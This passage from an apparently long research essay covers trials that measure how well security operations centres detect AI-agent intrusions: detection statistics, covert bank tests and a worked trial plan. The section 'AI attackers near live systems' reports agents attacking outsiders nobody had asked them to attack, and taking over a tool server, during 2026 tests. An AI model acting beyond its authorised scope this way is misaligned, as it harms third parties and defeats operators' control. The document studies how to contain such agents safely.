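| 2.7 hours | 93% | 20% |
| 5.3 hours | 99.5% | 36% |
| 15.4 hours | almost 100% | 72% |
| 42.6 hours | almost 100% | 97% |

The exercise team's advantage over a routine team, in percentage points, is greatest when an attack takes about 2.7 hours. An alert blue team can stop an attack that slow, but a routine one usually can't. Both teams usually fail against much faster attacks and usually succeed against much slower ones, so a trial is most misleading when the attacker needs a few hours. As AI agents get faster, this advantage may first grow and then shrink as the exercise team begins to fail too.

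Even when automatic containment doesn't end the attack, it can help by giving staff more time, as Microsoft intends. If it lengthened the attack from 5.3 hours to 10.6, the routine team's chance would rise from 36% to 59%.

Real response times vary more than this model assumes, because fewer people are on duty at night and at weekends. An attacker who can choose when to start will have more time than the 12-hour average implies. Response time should also be measured from the first alert rather than the attacker's first action, so defenders have less time if the attacker's early actions trigger no alert.

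### How closely the attack resembles ordinary work

The 93% and 49% figures are for an analyst with a sensitivity, d', of 3. d' is smaller against an attacker who uses stolen passwords and the network's own administration tools. The table below uses the same prevalence and costs as the earlier example, and the analyst again chooses the best criterion for each setting.

| Sensitivity (d') | Exercise | Routine |
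|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | close to 0% |
| 2 | 84% | 10% |
| 3 | 93% | 49% |
| 4 | 98% | 80% |
| 5 | 99% | 94% |

If the attack is obvious, the analyst recognises it in either setting. If it closely resembles administration, the exercise analyst still reports it most of the time, because almost any oddity is worth reporting when attacks are common. As a result, the analyst also reports 16% of harmless alerts at a d' of 2 and 31% at a d' of 1. In routine conditions, the same evidence hardly ever justifies a report. Real analysts probably don't follow the formula precisely when adjusting their criterion, so the routine figures for hard cases may be too low. Even if the true figure at a d' of 2 were 30% instead of 10%, a trial result of 84% would still greatly overstate routine detection.

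### Why no single correction works

Routine detection cannot be estimated by multiplying every trial result by the same factor, such as one half. The next table shows why by combining the calculations for alerts, automation and speed. It assumes that recognition and response time are independent, and uses the same response times of one and 12 hours.

| Attack | Exercise | Routine | Routine ÷ exercise |
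|---|---|---|---|
| Five alerts, 42.6 hours, software stops half | almost 100% | 97% | 0.97 |
| Three alerts, 15.4 hours, software stops half | almost 100% | 81% | 0.81 |
| One alert, 5.3 hours, software stops none | 93% | 17% | 0.19 |
| One alert, 29 minutes, software stops none | 36% | 2% | 0.05 |

The defenders are the same in every row, but the right correction ranges from almost nothing to a factor of nearly 20. The detection rate would be above 90% in each of the first three trials, so a reader couldn't tell from that rate alone which correction to use. They would need to know how many alerts each attack set off, how long it took and what the software stopped.

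Trials are most misleading when the attacker is quiet, needs only a few hours and looks like an administrator. An AI agent with a stolen password could fit that description well if its operator told it to be discreet. Most agents in published tests had no such instruction. A trial with a careless agent may therefore be a reasonable guide to how often a SOC would catch that agent, but a poor guide to how often it would catch a careful one.

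*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* gives a small example of how much the attacker's behaviour can matter. Its attack tool either explored widely or went almost straight for the payroll machine. Against the exploring attacker, damage and disruption together came to about 10,900 points when nobody responded and about 2,900 with human defenders. Against the direct attacker, the total was about 2,900 points in both cases, because the disruption the defenders caused cancelled out the damage they prevented. Only two people faced the first attacker and three the second, so the exact figures mean little, but a trial with only one of the attackers would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

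### Reporting a range

A trial report can deal with this uncertainty by giving the measured result and then a separate range for routine conditions, with the assumptions behind each end. Suppose a trial ran 20 intrusions, in which the software stopped 6, the blue team stopped 12 and 2 succeeded. The measured result is 18 of 20, or 90%. Because there were so few intrusions, a standard 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 70% to 97%. That interval applies to warned defenders on this test range and does not include the effect of removing the warning.

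The routine estimate must count the software's successes separately from the people's. People stopped 12 of the 14 intrusions that got past the software, or 86%. The optimistic case assumes that the software works as well in the company as it did on the range and that the attacks are loud and slow, so routine staff achieve about 94% of the blue team's success rate, which is the ratio in the first row of the last table once the software's share is removed. The pessimistic case assumes that the company's software is half as effective and that the attacks are quiet and take about five hours, so staff achieve only 19% of the blue team's success rate.

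| | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped by software | 3 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Stopped by people | 3 of the other 17 | 11 of the other 14 |
| Total | 6 of 20 (30%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |

The report would then state that warned defenders stopped 90% of the intrusions, and that an estimated 30–85% would fail in routine conditions, depending mainly on how quiet and fast the attacker was. It should explain that this range comes from two sets of assumptions and is not a confidence interval, and that sampling error in the original 20 intrusions would widen it further.

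The low end, where 14 of 20 intrusions succeed, matters most to someone deciding whether a model is safe to release.

The top of the range can also be higher than the trial result. If the organisers switched off automatic containment, or gave the blue team a network it had never seen, the optimistic case should adjust upwards for those handicaps. Adjusting only downwards assumes that every trial overstates detection, which is wrong when the team was overloaded and its tools only half worked.

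Much of the width of the 30–85% range comes from mixing different attacks. If the trial recorded the alerts, duration and automatic blocks for each intrusion, its report could give separate ranges for loud, slow attacks and quiet, fast ones. The estimate for the loud attacks would be about 85% if the software worked as well as it did in the trial. For the quiet ones, it would be between 30% and about 40%, depending on how well the company had set up its software.

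## Designing trials that resemble routine conditions

Organisers can narrow a range like 30–85% by making the trial more like ordinary work. They can add false alerts, night shifts and a penalty for disconnecting machines that people need. Surprise is the hardest condition to add, because most exercises are scheduled in advance.

### What exercise designers mean by realism

The R-EACTR framework, from an exercise guide by Dobson and colleagues, divides realism into environment, adversary, communications, tactics and roles. The environment includes a psychological element, which they consider the most difficult to simulate. This element consists of the daily schedule, including shift handovers and reports, and pressure from the pace of events and from superiors. No item in the framework covers whether the defenders expect an attack.

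Their main example is Cyber Forge 11, the 2016 Army exercise with the forced briefings. Its 21 defenders worked in a familiar room on their own base, ate their normal meals and kept up their weekly fitness training. Simulated employees logged in and sent email. But the exercise ran only from 08:00 to 16:00 each day, so the defenders knew nothing would happen overnight. Organisers also supplied intelligence tips to keep events moving and adjusted the script to the team's strengths and weaknesses.

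These choices make sense for training, since a team that sees nothing for three weeks gets little practice. A trial meant to estimate routine detection also needs to address a sixth aspect, how likely the defenders think an attack is.

### Covert tests on working systems

Financial regulators have written the most detailed rules for testing defenders without telling them. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), significant banks must undergo such a test at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA*. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the procedure, following the European Central Bank (ECB) framework TIBER-EU. According to its preamble, the tests are kept secret because security staff who knew of one would probably be more alert than usual, which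 would alter the result. The preamble does not estimate the size of this effect.

A small control team inside the firm manages the test. Only this team, the firm's management body, the testers, an outside threat-intelligence company and the responsible authority may know about it. The intelligence company spends about four weeks studying who might attack the firm and how. The head of the control team then chooses at least three attack scenarios, and the testers attack the firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network.

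The UK's CBEST scheme works similarly. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* allows about 14 weeks for the attack phase and 9 to 12 months for the whole project. The guide lists telling the SOC about the test as a form of manipulation that testers should report to the regulator. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* recommends a control group of a few senior people at the top of the incident-reporting chain, so that they hear about a suspected attack early enough to stop colleagues from calling the police.

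Defenders who discover the testers will usually treat them as real attackers. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) recommends letting them do so unless their response would harm the business or involve outsiders unnecessarily. For example, the control team should step in if defenders start shutting down critical servers. The team then pauses the test, reveals as little as possible and, with the authority's approval, looks for a way to continue in secret.

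As a last resort, the testers and defenders can continue the test together. One method is "catch-and-release", in which the defenders detect the testers, who then resume the attack. Guidance from the ECB (2025) allows this only in exceptional circumstances and after a suspension. The joint period counts towards the 12 weeks, but researchers should exclude it from detection rates because the defenders have by then been warned. Researchers should also report leg-ups separately, because testers who receive internal access skip the steps at which the defenders might have caught them.

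A covert test restores all four links of the detection chain, including the exclusions and half-configured products that a cyber range lacks, but it is expensive. The ECB's estimates of weekly hours total about 410 to 950 hours for the head of the control team and 250 to 530 for each other member. A team of five, including the head, would spend roughly 1,400 to 3,100 hours, before the firm pays any testers. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) gives cost as a reason for the usual three-year interval between tests.

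A bank tested every three years, with three scenarios per test, would collect nine results in nine years, too few for a useful detection rate. The tests are also meant to find weaknesses and help the firm fix them, not to measure detection rates. Pooling results across banks would help only if the attacks were similar, but the rules require scenarios tailored to each firm.

According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), the defenders write their report after receiving at least a draft of the testers' report. That helps them find attack steps they missed, but hindsight can make a vague suspicion look like a detection. Researchers should therefore rely on tickets and messages timestamped before anyone told the defenders about the test.

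### Long windows and random starts

A long window with a random start makes defenders much less certain about when they are being tested, even if they know that a test will happen. The EU's minimum attack phase of 12 weeks covers about 8% of a three-year testing cycle, so bank analysts who know about the cycle but not the date have little reason to attribute a strange sign-in to the testers.

If defenders know when the window opens and closes, their alertness depends on how organisers choose the start date. Suppose the organisers pick one week at random from 26. The chance of an attack in the first week is about 4%. If none has occurred by the start of week 20, seven weeks remain and the chance of an attack that week is about 14%. If none has occurred by the start of week 26, an attack that week is certain. The defenders therefore grow more alert as the window runs out, as a blue team does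 before an exercise.

Organisers can avoid this by giving every week the same chance of an attack, whatever has happened before. With a 1-in-26 chance each week, a quiet month tells the defenders nothing. About 36% of windows then contain no attack at all:

P(no attack in 26 weeks) = (1 − 1/26)²⁶ ≈ 0.36

Those empty windows show how often the defenders isolate a harmless machine or report an intruder who isn't there, which helps to distinguish better judgement from a greater readiness to raise the alarm. They also restore the boredom of routine work, which a three-day exercise can't reproduce.

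This design mostly affects whether analysts examine an alert and recognise it as an attack. The prevalence experiments described earlier support it indirectly, but nobody has compared the same SOC's performance in long and short windows. The main cost is keeping attackers ready for months. AI agents reduce that cost because they can start attacks at night or on weekends without overtime pay, although their human supervisors still have to be on duty.

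New accounts, firewall changes and unexplained meetings may also reveal the test before the attack begins. The ECB warns that control team members can find it hard to do their normal jobs without raising suspicion. CBEST delays its assessment of the firm's threat-intelligence staff until after the attack, because earlier questions might alert them. Researchers who want to survey analysts about their workload should also wait until then, or survey them regularly all year.

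### Simulated users and replayed alerts

On a cyber range, nearly all unusual activity comes from the red team unless the organisers create some of their own. Carnegie Mellon's free GHOSTS software simulates employees using their machines by opening websites, editing documents, sending email and running commands on a timetable. A few hundred simulated users generate ordinary traffic in which an intruder can hide.

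The most useful simulated employee may be an administrator. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, a simulated administrator occasionally connected to other machines and ran commands on them with remote administration tools that intruders also use. To measure false alerts, the researchers ran the network without an attacker and counted every attack step the system reported as a false alert. The doubling mentioned earlier was a rise from 1.7% to 3.3% in the average chance that the system falsely reported a given attack step at a given check.

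Organisers can also replay a real SOC's alerts, which contain oddities that nobody would think to script, such as a piece of furniture whose name resembles a database command. Each alert needs matching logs, because an analyst who looks up the machine's history and finds nothing will soon learn to recognise the replays. Organisers must also replace people's names and addresses consistently throughout the logs. Some alerts labelled harmless may come from real attacks that the SOC missed.

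The number of replayed alerts depends on the prevalence that organisers want:

alerts needed = alerts from the attack / prevalence

If an attack sets off three alerts, a trial needs about 30,000 alerts in total for attack alerts to make up 0.01% of them. A SOC that normally handles 1,000 alerts a day would take a month to receive that many. Fitting them into a three-day exercise would mean 10,000 a day, ten times the normal load. A short exercise can therefore match the usual workload or the usual rarity of attacks, but matching both requires a longer trial.

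Background activity restores the usual queue of alerts and makes attacks harder to recognize, but defenders still know they are in an exercise. The activity also costs money to build and check. Dobson and colleagues found that exercises become more expensive as they become more realistic, so they weigh the cost of each detail against its benefit. For measuring detection, more of the budget should probably go to simulating harmless administrative activity than to realistic office furniture.

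### Ordinary shifts and a price for shutdowns

Defenders in a trial should work their normal rota, including nights and weekends, while closing their usual tickets and answering customers. The trial then includes the delays that routine work causes before somebody examines an alert or acts on it. Managers who know the date may undermine this by adding their best analyst to the shift. The approach requires no special technology, but the organisation has to accept that its staff may do badly.

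The rules should also penalize needless disruption. In the cyber range study, every machine had an importance rating from 1 to 5. A defender who turned a machine off lost that many points at each step until the end of the run, and one who cut it off from other parts of the network lost half as many. If the study had counted only attack damage, it would have rated one automated defender equal to the human defenders against the attacker that explored widely, with simulated users present. Both allowed almost the same damage, about 1,800 points, but the automated defender caused about 12,500 points of disruption, compared with 1,100 for the humans.

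In theory, a scoring penalty can even compensate for attacks being too common. In the earlier worked example, attacks made up 1% of alerts in the exercise and 0.01% in routine conditions. The odds against an alert being real were therefore about 101 times as high in routine conditions. If the organisers multiply the penalty for a false alarm by 101, the best criterion c rises from about 0 to about 1.5, its value in routine conditions.

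People may not choose the actions that score best under the formula, and a penalty does not reproduce the habit of closing alerts too early after hundreds of harmless ones. Organisers can also strongly influence the result through the penalties they set. In the cyber range study, doing nothing scored better than any automated defender against the attacker that took a direct route. Attack damage would have had to count for roughly 30% more before any of the defenders scored better than doing nothing. Organisers should therefore fix the penalties before the trial and publish the damage and disruption figures separately.

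### Planting test attacks in the live queue

Airports test screeners while they work by using threat image projection, which inserts a stored picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener reports the weapon or misses it, the machine shows that it was artificial. Airports use this to measure detection and to keep screeners alert.

A SOC could do something similar by running harmless parts of an attack. For example, the control team could use a decoy account to sign in from an unusual place and list the machines it can reach. Any alerts would come from the SOC's own sensors and match the logs. This tests whether an analyst examines and recognises an alert on an ordinary shift, which a detection rate for whole intrusions can hide. It reveals less about how the team would respond as an intruder moved through the network.

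The difficulty is that planting attacks makes them more common, which in itself improves detection, as the extra displays did for Becker and colleagues' participants. The size of this effect in a SOC would depend on how many attacks the control team plants. The table assumes a SOC with 1,000 alerts a day, 0.01% of them from real attacks, and one alert for each planted attack. It also assumes that the analyst from the earlier example, with a d' of 3, adjusts the criterion perfectly to the new prevalence.

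| Planted attacks | Best hit rate | Time to collect 50 results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | – |
| One a month | 52% | More than four years |
| One a week | 60% | Nearly a year |
| One a day | 78% | 50 days |

Planting one attack a day would produce an estimate quickly, but it would be nearly 30 percentage points too high. In a SOC with 25,000 alerts a day, the same schedule would raise the best hit rate only to about 53%, so large SOCs can plant attacks much more often. Even with 50 results, the margin of error is about ±14 percentage points.

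This distortion matters only if the planting stops after the trial. If a SOC keeps planting attacks permanently, they become part of its routine conditions, and the higher hit rate applies to real attacks of the same kind. The gain may not extend to other kinds. Analysts who see planted password attacks every week might get better mainly at spotting stolen passwords, just as those participants improved most on the letter they saw most often.

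### The same attack with and without a warning

To measure the vigilance gap directly, researchers have to run the same attack against warned and unwarned defenders, with the warning assigned at random, which none of these designs does. Parsons and colleagues ran such an experiment on phishing with email users, but there is no published equivalent for an AI attacker and a working SOC.

The warned and unwarned groups should differ only in the warning. If the warned group also gets extra staff, the comparison will include the effect of the staffing. Both groups should know that their work may be assessed, because being observed can improve detection even when people don't expect an attack.

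Keeping the attack constant is harder with an AI agent, which may take a different route each time. Researchers could record one attack and replay it, which makes the alerts almost identical. But a recording can't react when the defenders change a password, so it is a fair test only up to their first response. Researchers who use live agents instead need more runs to average out the differences between attacks.

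The number of runs depends mostly on the size of the gap. To have an 80% chance of finding a real difference between detection rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Warned | Unwarned | Attacks needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 17% | 15 |
| 90% | 60% | 29 |
| 90% | 80% | 197 |

The formula assumes that attacks are independent, but a team that misses one attack will probably miss similar ones. Four attacks on one team therefore provide less information than one attack on each of four teams. If the correlation between results from the same team is 0.3, the four attacks provide only about as much information as two independent ones. Testing every team both with and without a warning reduces this problem, but a team may learn from its early attacks, so researchers should randomise the order.

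### Consent, disruption and suspicion

Covert tests deceive people at work. An analyst may cancel an evening with family to fight an intruder the employer hired, or feel humiliated after missing one. Employers have good reason to keep the date of a test secret, since real attackers give no notice and a warning would spoil the measurement, but this doesn't justify hiding the existence of the programme.

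General consent in advance is a reasonable compromise. The employer tells all security staff that covert tests take place, explains what testers may do to them, and promises not to use the results in anyone's appraisal. Staff representatives can agree the rules without knowing the dates. This may make people slightly more alert, but much less than announcing the date of a test would. University researchers may face stricter requirements, as in the Australian phishing study whose participants had to consent to the deception beforehand.

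Other employees need protection too. Under TIBER-EU, the attack plan must set ethical limits on deceiving people and explain how the testers will protect privacy. The EU rules require the control team to tell the defenders about the test once the attack phase ends. The testers and defenders then go through the attack together within ten weeks, so the people the test deceived at least learn from it.

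A more serious objection is that testing can harm real services. The European Commission lists crashes, data loss and data disclosure among the risks of testing live systems. Its regulation also requires the control team to consider the damage defenders might do when they respond. Testers need insurance and a record of earlier work. They must limit where and how long their tools can run, and remove any backdoors afterwards. Even so, a hospital or power company may reasonably decide that some systems are too dangerous to test.

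Responding to a test also takes time from other work. If six people spend two days on it, they use nearly 100 hours and may miss a real intruder. The control team can limit this by revealing the test as soon as the defenders have contained the attacker. It also needs a private way to identify the testers' activity quickly, in case a real attack starts at the same time.

Frequent tests could make defenders suspicious of every alert, or they could lead them to dismiss suspicious activity as a test. The harmless scans in Illinois and the first alert at OpenAI both show how easily people tolerate strange activity once they attribute it to a test. A SOC can forbid analysts from closing an alert just because it is probably a test. Only the control team should be able to confirm a test, and only after the analyst has reported the alert as a possible attack. The trial should also track false alarms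 and the time spent on each alert, which would reveal either effect.

### AI attackers near live systems

The incidents of summer 2026, in which OpenAI's agents and those at the AI Security Institute acted against outsiders nobody had asked them to attack, made it much harder to justify releasing an AI attacker on a working network. The rules for covert tests assume that testers understand which systems are off limits and will stop when told to. For example, the EU regulation normally requires the manager of an external red team to have at least five years' experience of such testing.

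The AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and made three changes before resuming most of its testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests in real time, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments.

In November the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, which covers tests of AI agents that can run code or reach networks. It recommends working out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools and access, giving it few permissions and short-lived passwords that operators can quickly revoke, and practising the emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on the model's built-in safeguards or on instructions, such as telling an agent to stay on the test network.

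Some of these precautions make a trial less realistic. An attacker without internet access can't look up a newly published flaw or download a tool, though organisers can supply copies of both. The server that supplies them needs protection too, since OpenAI's agents took over one used for that purpose. Requiring a person to approve each risky step is safer, but it slows the attack and gives defenders time they wouldn't have against a real AI intruder.

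Safety monitors can watch the trial in real time without alerting the defenders to the test if they are separate from the security operations center (SOC). They should see everything the agent does, be able to stop the agent without the defenders' help, and not discuss the test with the people on shift. Their observations must not be counted as detections.

A safer compromise is to simulate only the attacked network and have the defenders work as usual. The organisers build a small simulated branch office and send its logs to the company's working SOC, where the resulting alerts join the normal queue. The agent has no route to the internet or to the company's real machines. Analysts can isolate the office's machines or reset its passwords through a controlled connection. This preserves ordinary shifts, tickets and false alerts, but the simulated office lacks the forgotten old systems and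 human habits of a real one.

### A worked trial plan

The following plan uses simulated offices to measure the vigilance gap for AI attackers. Its figures are illustrative, and a pilot should check them first.

| Element | Plan |
|---|---|
| Duration | 26 weeks, the first four without attacks |
| Defenders | 16 SOCs on their ordinary rotas, with no extra staff |
| Alert load | About 1,000 alerts a day in each SOC, nearly all from its real work |
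| Attacks | Four per SOC, 64 in total, half with a warning |
| Length of each attack | At most 24 hours |
| People who know the dates | A control team of four per SOC, the attack operators and the safety monitors |

Each SOC monitors four simulated offices, and the agent attacks each office once. If it attacked one office four times, analysts would soon learn to watch that office. Simulated employees and administrators create harmless alerts at the same rate as the company's real offices. The four quiet weeks at the start let analysts get used to the new names in their alert queue.

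Two of the four attacks are loud because the agent has only an objective. The other two are quiet because the agent also has a stolen password and an instruction to avoid detection. Each SOC faces all four attacks in random order, at least two weeks apart, and is warned about one loud attack and one quiet one. The pilot tests whether the four offices are about equally hard to defend.

For a warned attack, the SOC learns two days ahead that a red team will be active during an eight-day window. The attack starts at a random hour in the first seven days, so the organisers can use the time before it to measure how often warned defenders raise false alarms. For an unwarned attack, the organisers draw the hour at random from the whole week. Staff have agreed to covert tests at some point in the next two years, but don't know that this trial is taking place or when it ends. When the control team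 reveals an attack, they describe it as part of the general programme of covert tests.

If a loud attack sets off five alerts and a quiet attack sets off one, each SOC receives 12 attack alerts among roughly 182,000, or about 0.007%, which is close to the prevalence measured in Illinois. Logs and tickets show separately whether the software raised an alert, when someone opened it, whether that person recognised an attack, and when the team acted.

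With 32 attacks in each group, the trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as that between catch rates of 90% and 60%. If warned defenders caught 28 attacks and unwarned defenders caught 18, the gap would be 31 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10 to 52. That interval is wide but excludes zero, and the comparison is between the same teams facing similar attacks. Reliably detecting a gap of ten points would take about six times as many attacks.

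Running the agents would cost far less than building the offices and paying the control teams and safety monitors. Even at five times the $50 cost of the fastest Zero Energy run, 64 attacks would cost about $16,000.

Each attack ends when the agent reaches its objective, when the defenders contain it, or after 24 hours. The control team ends it early if the defenders are about to shut down a real service, contact the police or call in outside investigators. The team records what the defenders had recognised by then, so that any detection still counts.

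If a real intrusion occurs at one of the companies, the trial there stops until that company's SOC has dealt with it. If an agent makes a connection outside its simulated office, or the emergency shutdown fails, the safety monitors stop every agent at all 16 SOCs. Attacks resume only after the organisers have found and fixed the cause and tested the shutdown again.
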